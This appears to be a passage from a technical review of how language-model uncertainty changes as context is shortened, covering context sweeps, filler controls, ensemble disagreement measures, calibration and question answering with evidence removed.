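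The exponent depends on whether one uses perplexity or log loss, because perplexity is an exponential of log loss. With log loss, the average exponent was 1.18, so each tenfold band contributes about two-thirds as much as the one before. If this law continued indefinitely, about 44% of the benefit of word order from beyond 10 tokens would still come from beyond 1,000 tokens, which is further than Barenholtz measured.

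Another control shows that a fall in perplexity during a context sweep may not reflect lower data uncertainty. Barenholtz ran the models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, and perplexity still fell as the context grew, at about the same rate as on real text. If every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, the data uncertainty is the same at every window, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The entire fall must therefore come from a reduction in the model's own error. The model starts with probabilities suited to ordinary text and adjusts as the random tokens accumulate. On these sequences the difference between intact and shuffled context was close to zero, as expected.

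Shuffled words still carry information about the topic, so shuffled text is not a true placebo. The result does not estimate the full value of the context, since it leaves out whatever a reader could learn from the words alone. It may also overstate the value of order, because shuffled text is unlike anything the model was trained on. O'Connor and Andreas dealt with this by training a separate model on each kind of damaged text, but Barenholtz used the same models throughout.

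Barenholtz also shuffled whole sentences without changing the word order within them. Sentence order mattered mostly within the last 100 tokens, and most of the long-range benefit remained after shuffling. In a separate test on fiction and TED talks, Barenholtz deleted one earlier sentence at a time. Deleting a nearby sentence made the prediction worse about 90% of the time, compared with 55 to 60% for sentences more than 500 tokens back. Random effects alone would give about 50%, so most distant sentences probably contribute very little individually.

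### How far back a single word depends

An average can keep falling even if most words gain nothing from distant text. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much context individual predictions need. Their minimum context length is the smallest number of preceding tokens that meets two conditions:

- The model's most probable next token is the one that actually comes next.
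- Its probability is at least 0.2 higher than that of the runner-up.

The experiment used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and six collections of text, including news, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. For 75 to 80% of passages of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from long documents, the models needed at most the last 96 tokens, or about 70 words, to predict the next word. The smallest window was 32 tokens, and the next for long documents was 96, so the experiment can't show how many predictions needed only a few words.

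The percentage covers only the cases where the model was both correct and confident with the full context, because Vakilian and colleagues excluded the rest. They did this to limit the influence of the models' weaknesses, but it also removed every word that remained uncertain after thousands of tokens. Predictable words, such as the second half of a common phrase, are likely to pass the filter and to need little context. Words that depend on a detail from many pages earlier are more likely to fail it, especially with models of this size.

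Requiring the model to predict the actual next word also creates a problem when several words would fit. In one example, a medium-length context leads the model to predict "friend" where the text has "neighbour". "Friend" makes sense there, but the context still counts as too short under this measure.

A second version of the measure, the distributionally aware minimum context length, doesn't use the actual next word. It is the smallest number of preceding tokens for which the model's probabilities are close to those it gives with the full context:

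smallest k such that JSD(q_k, q_full) ≤ ε

Here q_k is the model's distribution with k tokens, after any adjustment for generating text, such as dropping the least likely words. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. The limit ε was 0.1 or 0.2. If two words are equally likely with the full context, a shorter context can give one of them a probability of up to 64% under a limit of 0.1, or up to 77% under a limit of 0.2 (both calculated with natural logarithms).

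With the looser limit, short contexts were still usually enough, though less often than under the original measure. With the stricter limit, the results were spread more evenly. In shorter documents, many predictions needed either very little of the text or nearly all of it. How much context a word "needs" therefore depends heavily on how closely the probabilities must match.

This version assumes that the full-context distribution is the right one to match. A model that ignored everything more than 50 tokens back would never need more than 50 tokens, even in a detective story whose last line depends on the first chapter. A model whose predictions got worse on long inputs would appear to need almost the whole text, because only the same long input would reproduce those worse predictions. The measure describes how much context a model uses, which equals how much the text requires only if the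 model uses the context well.

Vakilian and colleagues shortened the context by masking the earlier tokens. If the mask also hid the start token, the resulting first-token effects may have made short contexts look less adequate than they are.

### Scoring the same words at every width

Shannon's subject guessed the seventh letter of each passage with six letters visible and the eighth with seven visible, so the target changed along with the amount of context. With only 100 letters per row, this produced noticeable jumps. A larger sample would remove the jumps but not a systematic difference between early and late words.

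Suppose an encyclopedia article opens with names and dates and continues with plainer prose, and an ideal predictor's average loss is 3 bits per word on the opening and 2 bits per word on the rest, regardless of how much context it is given. A sweep over context lengths that scores the opening words with short contexts and the later words with long ones would show loss falling by 1 bit per word, even though the added context made no difference.

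The C4 curve mixes the effect of context length with the effect of position on the page. Scheibner and colleagues removed no more than the first 100 characters of each web page, so the predicted words are near the top of the page for short windows and far down it for long ones. Their Wikipedia curve is less affected because they split long articles into several passages, many of which start mid-article. Log loss also kept falling on Wikipedia as the context grew, so position is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

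Shim (2025) checked for the problem directly in *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. The main experiment moved a window through the first 1,600 tokens of a book and recorded the entropy of the next token. The targets were tokens 4 to 1,003 with a 3-token window and tokens 601 to 1,600 with a 600-token window, so the two window sizes shared only 403 targets.

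In the check, Shim scored the same block of 1,000 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with 3 and 600 tokens of context, then repeated this with two later blocks. Llama 3.3's average entropy was 11.6 to 11.7 bits with the shorter window and 0.12 to 0.13 bits with the longer one. Position clearly had almost nothing to do with a fall this large. In the main experiment, entropy rose from 0.109 to 0.116 bits between 300 and 600 tokens of context, but this rise is smaller than the difference between blocks, so it is unclear from these data whether the longer window helped or hurt.

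Even with fixed targets, the *Alice* curve doesn't measure the ambiguity of English. Shim attributes the near-zero entropy to memorization, since the book is very likely in the training data. Once the window is long enough to identify the passage, the model can recite what follows.

With fixed targets, the experimenter chooses token j once and has the model predict it from tokens j − k to j − 1 for every width k. Word difficulty then cancels out of the comparison, so it takes fewer items to detect differences between widths. Because the target stays the same and each window contains all the narrower ones, it is also exactly true that an ideal predictor's average uncertainty can't rise as the window widens. But every target must have enough text before it to fill the widest window, so Barenholtz had to leave out any document shorter than 1,104 tokens, and none of the targets came from the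 opening of a document.

### When irrelevant text does harm

Unlike an ideal predictor, language models don't always ignore irrelevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. They also checked whether the model could still recite the information and the question word for word.

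With the longest preceding text, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On a simpler task, adding three numbers from a list, its accuracy fell from 96% to 37% within 7,000 tokens, while its success at reciting fell by only 8 points. Across tasks and models, performance dropped by between 13.9% and 85%.

One of their examples uses 25,000 spaces as filler. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without the filler, the model answers 146. With it, the model correctly writes that x2 is 100, then concludes that it can't determine x3 because the value of x2 is missing. An experimenter who read this answer as a report of ambiguity would be wrong, because the text still determines x3.

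Du and colleagues blamed length, partly because accuracy also fell when they masked the filler so that the model could not see it. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes this for simple retrieval. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and measured the probability of the correct code in five models with up to 3 billion parameters. Visible filler made of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence had almost no effect on four of the models. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was still at least 96% accurate with 32,000 tokens of visible filler. When Liu masked the same filler but left the other tokens in their original positions, accuracy fell to about 50%. Masking left a gap in the positions unlike anything in training, so it is a poor test of the effect of length.

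Statements that gave the river a different code worsened predictions much more than neutral filler did. But these statements, unlike filler, are relevant to the prediction. If a text gives two codes and no reason to prefer either, an ideal predictor would give each a probability of one half. With n rival codes, its loss would be log(n + 1). The table compares this loss with the average loss that Liu reports for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

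| Rival codes in the text | Loss from ambiguity alone (nats) | Measured loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

On this reading, ambiguity accounts for half or slightly more of the loss caused by rival codes, and the rest is model error. Liu found that the loss was closely related to how much the model attended to the correct statement, and only weakly to the length of the text.

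The type of filler also matters. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, but only 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Blank space is strange input for a model, which makes it a less pure placebo than it appears. Liu did not test visible neutral text on these questions at greater lengths, so these results do not contradict the harm that Du and colleagues found on reasoning tasks with 30,000 tokens of ordinary essays. All these models are small or about two years old, and the leading models of 2026 may be less affected by filler.

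When an experiment varies how much context a model sees, the safest comparison keeps the total length constant. The experimenter fills the unused part of each short window with ordinary text on another subject, after checking that it contains no competing answers. This filler goes before the real context so that the words nearest the target stay the same.

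## Disagreement between models reading the same shortened text

Log loss alone can't separate data uncertainty from the model's own error, but comparing several models directly measures part of that error. If two models read the same ten words and give different probabilities for the next one, the difference can't come from the text, so at least one model must be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied this by varying the amount of context and recording how far models disagreed at each width.

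Most of their comparisons were between models with the same architecture and training text but different random seeds, which determine details such as the network's starting parameters. Running a single network many times with dropout, as Liu and Liu did for word senses, takes less compute but probably reveals less disagreement, because all the passes come from one finished training run. In experiments with small models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement found between two independently trained models.

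### Two measures of disagreement

BALD, introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011), is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

Houlsby and colleagues designed BALD to choose which examples people should label next. BALD is high when the average prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident, so a label would be evidence against some of them. Bickford Smith and colleagues caution that BALD is often better read as an estimate of how much information one more label would give about the model's parameters. That amount can differ greatly from the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove.

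Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer the geometric spread, which is an amount of log loss. It starts from a pooled prediction, the geometric mean of the probabilities q_1 to q_S that S models give:

q_G(y) = (1/Z) × [q_1(y) × … × q_S(y)]^(1/S)

Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to one. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives this pool from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the models' average log loss is higher than the pool's by −log Z, whichever answer is right. This difference, the spread, is zero when all the models agree, and an experimenter can compute it without knowing the answer.

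If L̄ is the models' average log loss and L_G is the pool's, then

L̄ − H(Y|X) = spread + [L_G − H(Y|X)]

The left side is the average model error. The term in brackets is the pool's own error, which includes any mistake that all the models make. This term can't be negative, so the average model error is at least as large as the spread. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of the error and the bracketed term the invisible part.

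Measuring disagreement among only two or three models understates how much a larger group would disagree. The published figures therefore include a correction factor of S/(S − 1), where S is the number of models in the group. This doubles each measure for pairs and increases it by half for groups of three.

### Agreement without knowledge

Suppose half the sentences in a set use "bank" to mean a riverbank and half to mean a financial institution, and each contains a word that settles the meaning, such as "ferry" or "mortgage". Two models both ignore these words and give each sense a probability of 0.5. Their predictions are identical, so BALD and the spread are both zero. But an ideal predictor would have no uncertainty, so the models' entire 1 bit of entropy comes from ignoring those words.

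The table compares this case with three others. Where the models disagree, one gives the riverbank a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. All figures in the table are in bits.

| Predictions | What the text allows | Average log loss | Data uncertainty | Spread | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 50/50 | One sense | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both 50/50 | Two equally likely senses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
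| 90/10 and 10/90 | One sense | 1.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | Two equally likely senses | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0 |

When the models disagree, BALD is 0.53 bits whether or not the text makes the word's sense clear. The same predictions also give the same log loss in both cases. An experimenter therefore cannot use disagreement or log loss to determine whether the text was ambiguous. The same is true of the average entropy of the individual models, which researchers often use to estimate data uncertainty. Adding a third model would help only if it used the decisive word to make its prediction.

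Something similar happens early in the training of real models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. Between training steps 16 and 256, the runs' predictions became much more alike, because all of them were learning how common each word is and barely using the preceding text. From step 256 to about step 2,000, their predictions diverged as the runs started to use context in different ways. Log loss fell throughout, so treating disagreement as the whole of model uncertainty would wrongly suggest that the models got worse during this second period.

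Finished models from different companies also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between the two models. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If this pattern extends to next-word prediction, agreement between better models in a context sweep could be less reassuring, even though they make fewer mistakes.

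### Entropy and the calibration assumption

For a fully calibrated model, whose average entropy equals its average log loss, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also show how much of the entropy is model error. Take all the cases in which such a model outputs one particular set of probabilities. By the definition of calibration, the right answers in those cases occur with exactly those probabilities. The model's average entropy is therefore H(Y|q), the uncertainty of someone who sees the model's output but not the text. An ideal reader of the text has uncertainty H(Y|X). The difference between the two is information about the answer that is in the text but missing from the output:

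average entropy = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|q)

For a calibrated model, the last term is also the whole of the model error. The identity builds on work on weather forecasts by Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. Bröcker proved that a forecaster's average score splits into the uncertainty that remains given the forecast and a penalty for poor calibration. For log loss, this gives

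log loss = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|q) + calibration error

Calibration removes only the last term. In the example with "ferry" and "mortgage", both models are perfectly calibrated, because each sense is correct in half of the cases where they give it a probability of 50%. Yet all of their entropy is model error, so good calibration doesn't show that entropy comes from ambiguity.

The evidence for calibration is good under the conditions tested. On recent web pages, the Pythia and Qwen models' confidence in the most likely next token differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model. However, every scored token had at least 64 tokens before it, so the tests left out the shortest windows. The tests also detect errors by trying to correct them, so a small improvement could mean that there was little to correct or that the correction was poor.

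Distillation may have made Qwen3 8B overconfident in the tests by Scheibner and colleagues. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the base version, from before that training. Rescaling its probabilities, which should correct general overconfidence, improved log loss by less than 0.01%. The two groups used different texts, but the comparison suggests that the overconfidence comes from the later training. A base model is therefore the safer choice for a context sweep that relies on entropy.

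### The sweep

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took 128 passages from 77 books in the test set of PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. Each passage supplied 128 consecutive targets, for a total of 16,384. The targets stayed the same as the context limit doubled at each step, up to 32,768 tokens for the Qwen models and 2,048 for the others.

To save computation, each run at the larger limits scored several neighbouring targets together. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, for example, the 128 targets in a run had between 1,921 and 2,048 tokens before them. At limits of 16 or less, the number of tokens before each target was exactly the limit.

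The experimenters recomputed the models' internal representations from scratch for each shortened text. A language model normally stores its representations of earlier tokens, and these contain information from the tokens before them. If the experimenters had deleted the first half of a passage but kept the stored representations of the second half, the deleted text could still have influenced the prediction.

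The sweep covered five groups of models. Pythia, Delphi and two groups from the DataDecide project each had three models per size that differed only in their seeds. One DataDecide group was trained on C4, which consists of web pages, and the other on Dolma, which also includes books and code. The fifth group paired Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size.

Disagreement generally fell sharply over the first few tokens of context and then changed little. To measure the later change, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a straight line to the spread against the logarithm of context length, for contexts of 32 tokens or more. The table gives their slopes in thousandths of a nat per token for each doubling of the context.

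| Models | Widest context (tokens) | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, three pairs | 32,768 | −1.9 to −1.1 |
| DataDecide trained on Dolma, four sizes | 2,048 | −0.9 to −0.6 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 2,048 | −0.3 |
| DataDecide trained on C4, 1.28 billion parameters | 2,048 | +3.9 |

Resampling the books gave 95% intervals of −0.8 to 0.2 for the Pythia slope and 2.5 to 5.9 for the C4 slope, so only the Pythia interval includes zero. BALD behaved similarly to the spread. The fitted range includes the end of the initial drop, so the decline at long contexts may be even smaller than the negative slopes suggest.

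For the Qwen pairs, the total fall over ten doublings is 0.011 to 0.019 nats, roughly a tenth of the spread for pairs of this size on web text, which is about 0.12 to 0.15 nats per token. The rise for the C4 models is less negligible, at about 0.024 nats over six doublings, compared with a spread of only about 0.1 nats for DataDecide models of that size on web text.

Disagreement probably rose because long stretches of an old book are unfamiliar to models trained only on web pages. It fell slightly among models with the same architecture trained on Dolma, which includes books. If this explanation is right, extra context increased the C4 models' error, which is the effect Hüllermeier and Waegeman expected from more input. Repeating the sweep on long web pages would be a simple check.

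The Qwen results are harder to interpret than the others because the two models in each pair come from different generations, with different training data and methods. Some of their disagreement may arise because Qwen3 is the better model, and that would be weak evidence of how much two runs of the same training would differ. The Qwen group is also the only one with contexts longer than 2,048 tokens.

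Nobody knows how many of the test books were in the models' training data. If the models had memorized a book, as Llama 3.3 probably had with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, their agreement at long windows would come from recall and would not show how they handle new text of the same length.

### What this means for the curve

The sharp initial drop shows that very short windows increase model error as well as data uncertainty, so results at the shortest contexts in a sweep mix the two. The differences in log loss between Scheibner and colleagues' four models at contexts below 100 characters also suggest this.

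Models might disagree more on short windows because fragments are unfamiliar, or because small differences in raw scores matter more when no answer has strong support, as with the word-sense classifier. In both cases the disagreement counts as model error, because it is the part of the log loss that the pool avoids.

An experimenter with several models can partly correct for this by plotting the pool's log loss at each width instead of the models' average log loss. The pool's curve leaves out the error that appears as disagreement, so its fall is usually a better estimate of the information in the hidden text. The fall still includes any change in the error that the models share.

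That shared error is probably most of the total. On recent web text, the Pythia models with 405 million parameters had an average log loss of 0.588 nats per byte. Assuming a floor of 0.334, their average error is 0.254 nats per byte. Their spread of 0.030 nats accounts for about 12% of that error, or 9% if the floor is 0.260. With the higher floor, the spread accounts for an estimated 5% to 15% of the error across all the groups of models that differed only in their seeds.

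A flat line beyond the first few tokens therefore shows only that roughly a tenth of the model error is nearly constant, if the web-text figures carry over to books. The rest could be rising or falling as passages get longer, so the line doesn't show that the remaining entropy is ambiguity. For example, all three Pythia runs might be too small to use the same clue 1,000 tokens back.

Disagreement is more useful for finding individual predictions where a model is wrong. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from five models by different developers. Among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, its wrong answers differed from the other models' answers significantly more than its right ones did. This contrast weakened as the model's own answers became more varied.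 In a context sweep, disagreement may therefore help most when a model is confident and least at short windows, where its probabilities are spread out.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran a similar test on next-word prediction. They used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the true probabilities and measured how far the smaller models' predictions were from them in each context. For the largest Qwen pair, the spread explained 54% of the variation in this distance, and one model's entropy explained 10%. For the largest Pythia models in the test, the spread explained 35% and entropy 27%. The stand-in for the Qwen pairs was Qwen2.5-72B, which may make some of the same mistakes as the smaller Qwen models, and the test can't detect those. Every prediction again had at least 64 tokens of context.

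Barenholtz's sequences of random tokens would allow a test with a known answer, because any fall in log loss on them is a fall in model error. Running models with several different seeds on these sequences would show how much of that fall appears as a change in disagreement between the models and how much is a change in the error they share.

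## Question answering with part of the evidence removed

Next-word sweeps score one token at a time, but the answer to a question is often several words long. Many commercial models don't report the probability of a whole answer, so experimenters ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model gives each answer. Van Buuren (2026) used this method in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* while hiding more and more of the paragraph that contained the answer.

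### Cutting the paragraph short

The experiment borrows an idea from multiple imputation, a statistical method for data with gaps. If a health survey is missing some people's weights and a statistician fills every gap with the average, the completed table will contain too few obese people. In multiple imputation, the statistician fills each gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis on each completed table, and counts the variation between the results as part of the uncertainty. The more data is missing, the more the results should vary.

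By analogy, a language model that sees only part of a paragraph must implicitly fill in the rest when it answers, so its answers should vary more as it sees less. Covert and colleagues analysed a similar gap-filling method, but here the model fills the gap and answers in one run, so nobody can check whether the text it filled in was realistic.

Van Buuren used one question about each of 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer in SQuAD is a short phrase from the paragraph. Van Buuren gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each question with the first 0, 10, 30, 50 or 100% of the paragraph's characters. The model gave ten answers of one to three words at each level. Accuracy is the share of the ten answers that were correct.

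Comparing the answers given with the full paragraph to those given without it produces four groups. The examples all come from one paragraph about Super Bowl 50, the 2016 American football final.

| Group | Share of questions | Answers without the paragraph | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 13.5% | Always the same, and right | Which team represented the AFC? "Denver Broncos" |
| Biased | 10.2% | Always the same, and wrong | What does AFC stand for? "Asian Football Confederation" |
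| Uncertain | 43.8% | Varied | What was the theme? "Legacy Game", "Celebration of Champions" and others |
| Other | 32.5% | – | – |

In the first three groups, the model was right every time when it saw the full paragraph. The "other" group, about a third of the questions, therefore consists of those it did not always answer correctly even when the text contained the answer. A strict comparison of wordings may account for some of these errors.

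In the biased example, the model fails to respond to real ambiguity. AFC stands for American Football Conference in the paragraph, but it is also the usual abbreviation for the Asian Football Confederation. An ideal predictor given only the question would divide its probability between them. The model answered with the Asian body every time, much as a word-sense classifier defaults to the most common sense. Its answers were just as uniform for the Broncos question, which it got right, so no score computed from the ten answers alone could distinguish the two cases.

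### Ten answers, two scores

Van Buuren computed two scores from each set of ten answers. Confidence is the share of the most common answer, and entropy uses the shares of all the different answers as probabilities. With only two different answers, each score determines the other. With more, they can separate:

| How the ten answers split | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Expected accuracy if calibrated |
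|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.10 |

Confidence ignores everything about the less common answers. Entropy more than doubles when five copies of a second answer become five separate answers.

The last column follows from how van Buuren measures accuracy. If a model gives each answer k with probability p_k, and that answer is right with the same probability, a randomly chosen sample is right with probability Σ p_k². For the third row this is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an accuracy below its confidence in many cases, so the diagonal that van Buuren uses to mark perfect calibration is the wrong reference line.

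As more of the paragraph was removed, accuracy fell, entropy rose and confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. The contrast was clearest in a subset of 148 "context-sensitive" questions, where accuracy dropped to 0.05 but confidence only to 0.52. Van Buuren concludes that entropy responds properly to missing information and that confidence does not.

The gap between 0.05 and 0.52 comes partly from how van Buuren selected the subset. A question qualified if removing the paragraph lowered accuracy by at least 0.6 and entropy was at most 0.05 nats with the paragraph and at least 0.5 without it. With ten samples, entropy of at most 0.05 means that all ten answers agreed. They must also have been right, since accuracy had to fall by at least 0.6, so accuracy without the paragraph could be no higher than 0.4. Choosing questions because the model got them wrong makes even a calibrated model look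 overconfident, as with the word-sense test set 42D. The 0.5 minimum also excludes every question with nine or ten identical answers without the paragraph, so entropy without it is guaranteed to be fairly high.

Some overconfidence probably remains after allowing for this. Sampling error aside, a calibrated model with an average confidence of 0.52 would have an accuracy of at least 0.27 on questions not selected by their outcomes. The biased group, which is outside the subset, is also clear evidence that the model can be consistently wrong.

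The results on all 400 questions give a fairer comparison of the two scores, and the difference is small. Van Buuren fitted regressions that predict a question's accuracy from either entropy or confidence. With 10 to 50% of the paragraph visible, entropy explained 24 to 25% of the variance in accuracy and confidence explained 19 to 21%. In the context-sensitive subset, entropy explained 31 to 36% and confidence 25 to 31%, so both scores still left most of the variance unexplained. Entropy did better in all six comparisons, but by at most 5.7 percentage points, and van Buuren gives no margin of error for the differences.

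Part of entropy's advantage over confidence may come from how accuracy is defined. In the table, the 5/5 split and the 5/1/1/1/1/1 split have the same confidence but different expected accuracies, because the rarer answers count too. If accuracy counted only whether the most common answer was right, a calibrated model would score 0.5 in both cases, and confidence would predict that score perfectly. Anyone who plans to use only the most common answer would need to rerun the comparison with that definition.

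Van Buuren sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. For one-token answers with probabilities of 50, 25 and 25%, it changes the probabilities to about 57, 21 and 21%, so the model looks surer than it is. A sample of ten also overstates the top answer's share when there are many candidates. With twenty equally likely answers, each has a probability of 5%, but ten samples contain at least one repeat about 93% of the time, which gives a confidence of 0.2 or more. Entropy can be too high because two wordings of the same answer count as two answers.

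### The resolution ratio

To express how much a piece of context helps, van Buuren introduces the resolution ratio:

ρ(C) = max(0, H₀ − H(C)) / H₀

H₀ is the entropy of the answers without any context, and H(C) is their entropy with context C. The ratio is 1 when the context removes all the entropy and 0 when it removes none or, by definition, when H₀ is zero. For the question about the theme of Super Bowl 50, van Buuren lists five answers given without the paragraph, two of them identical, which gives an entropy of 1.33 nats. With the paragraph, every answer was "Golden anniversary", so the ratio is 1.

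In the full sample, the ratio for the whole paragraph was 0.81. This is probably the ratio of the average entropies, or an average over only the questions where H₀ is above zero. A plain average over all 400 questions could be at most about 0.76, because the memorised and biased questions, nearly 24% of the total, started with no entropy and so have a ratio of 0.

An experimenter can compute the ratio for any model because it needs only repeated answers. But it measures how much the spread of answers falls, not whether the answers improve. On the AFC question, the ratio is 0 even though the paragraph turned ten wrong answers into ten right ones. The ratio is also 0 for a useful cue that properly raises entropy, like "steep" before "bank". A misleading paragraph that made the model repeat one wrong answer would get a ratio of 1.

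Replacing negative values with zero also biases the ratio upward when it is averaged over questions. Two sets of ten answers to the same prompt differ by chance, so entropy can fall or rise even when the added context is completely useless. The ratio is positive when entropy falls and 0 when it rises, so the average would be positive. Van Buuren also reports the Information Dependence Index, which is the change in accuracy from no context to full context. It is 1 for the AFC question. The index and the ratio together are much more informative than the ratio alone.

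### What the missing text supplied

The question about the theme has one correct answer whether or not the paragraph is visible. Someone who remembered the event would be certain of it, so the spread in the model's answers is model uncertainty. The paragraph supplies the missing fact, as a dictionary would for someone who doesn't know what "kichwa" means in Swahili. Most of van Buuren's sweep therefore probably measures what happens when a model loses access to facts it has not memorised, which is useful to know but different from measuring its response to ambiguity. AFC is an exception, because the paragraph shows which organisation the abbreviation refers to.

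Cutting paragraphs by percentage can also make sudden drops in uncertainty look gradual. If the answer is 40% of the way through a paragraph, the model must guess with the first 30% visible but can read the answer with the first 50% visible, so its uncertainty should fall in one step. Because answers appear in different places, averaging over many questions turns these steps into a smooth curve, which could wrongly suggest that each additional sentence removes a little uncertainty. Van Buuren notes that the cut doesn't remove relevant text evenly. Sorting the questions by whether the answer was still visible would show how much of the curve comes from these steps.

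There was also no placebo context, so the shorter input could have had an effect of its own. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, controlled for this by making two versions of each text, one without a sentence that annotators had marked as evidence for the answer and one without a different sentence of exactly the same number of tokens. Four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from collections that require combining several facts.

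In 63 to 78% of the pairs in the preliminary data, neither deletion changed the answer. In the main test, Lei and Liu took the pairs with unchanged answers and checked which deletion changed each of several measures more. A measure that responded only to the amount of missing text would change more when the key sentence was deleted half the time.

| Measure of change | Larger for the key sentence |
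|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of the original answer | 53.9% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between the first-word probabilities | 70.3% |
| SELD score | 82.7% |

The SELD score compares the model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary before and after the deletion, at the first word of the answer. It is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. Shifting all the scores by the same amount or stretching them by the same factor doesn't change the correlation, so a simple loss of confidence doesn't affect the SELD score. Most of the change was in the relative scores of words that the model was very unlikely to choose.

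So for these questions, a model's confidence in its answer can tell us almost nothing about which sentence is missing. This is partly because Lei and Liu looked only at unchanged answers, where confidence is less likely to change. Some models may also have been able to answer from their training or from the rest of the text. A high SELD score shows that removing the sentence affected the model, but not that it made the model more uncertain, so SELD can't replace entropy in a context sweep.

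Keeping the amount of evidence constant reveals a similar weakness. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) takes multi-step reasoning questions from MuSiQue and shows the model two of the three paragraphs that support each answer. The model usually answered correctly only when it saw the paragraph for the last step. Before training with the paper's method, its confidence was about the same for every pair of paragraphs, so it depended on how much evidence the model saw, not on whether that evidence settled the question. After training, confidence stayed low until the last paragraph was included. A test that only lengthened the text, like van Buuren's, could not have detected this, because longer texts usually also contain more of the decisive evidence.

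### Wrong answers from insufficient passages

Many systems search for relevant passages and add them to the prompt before the model answers. These passages may be on the right subject but not contain enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In one of their examples, the question is what country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

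This definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a language model can apply it to new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues used it to sort questions from three collections and compared how several models answered them.

When the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Adding passages also made them less willing to abstain in general:

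| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Much of this drop is appropriate because many of the passages contained the answer. The wrong answers the model gave when the passages were insufficient are better evidence that relevant-looking text can make a model answer when it should not.

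The models also answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to facts the models had learned in training. Others came from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or from passages that supplied one missing step. "Insufficient" describes only the passages, so a confident answer can be justified when the model learned the missing facts in training.

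A further experiment tested whether a model's confidence already reflects the sufficiency of the context. Joren and colleagues predicted wrong answers from the model's rating of its own answer, then added the sufficiency label to the prediction. In many settings, the label raised accuracy by 2 to 10% on the questions that the system answered rather than declined, so it contained information that the self-rating lacked. The label did not help the open model Gemma on MuSiQue, where most answers were wrong anyway.

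### Medical cases with findings left out

A model can't have memorized the facts about an invented patient, so leaving out a test result can create real data uncertainty. This makes medical cases a better test of ambiguity than questions about famous football games.

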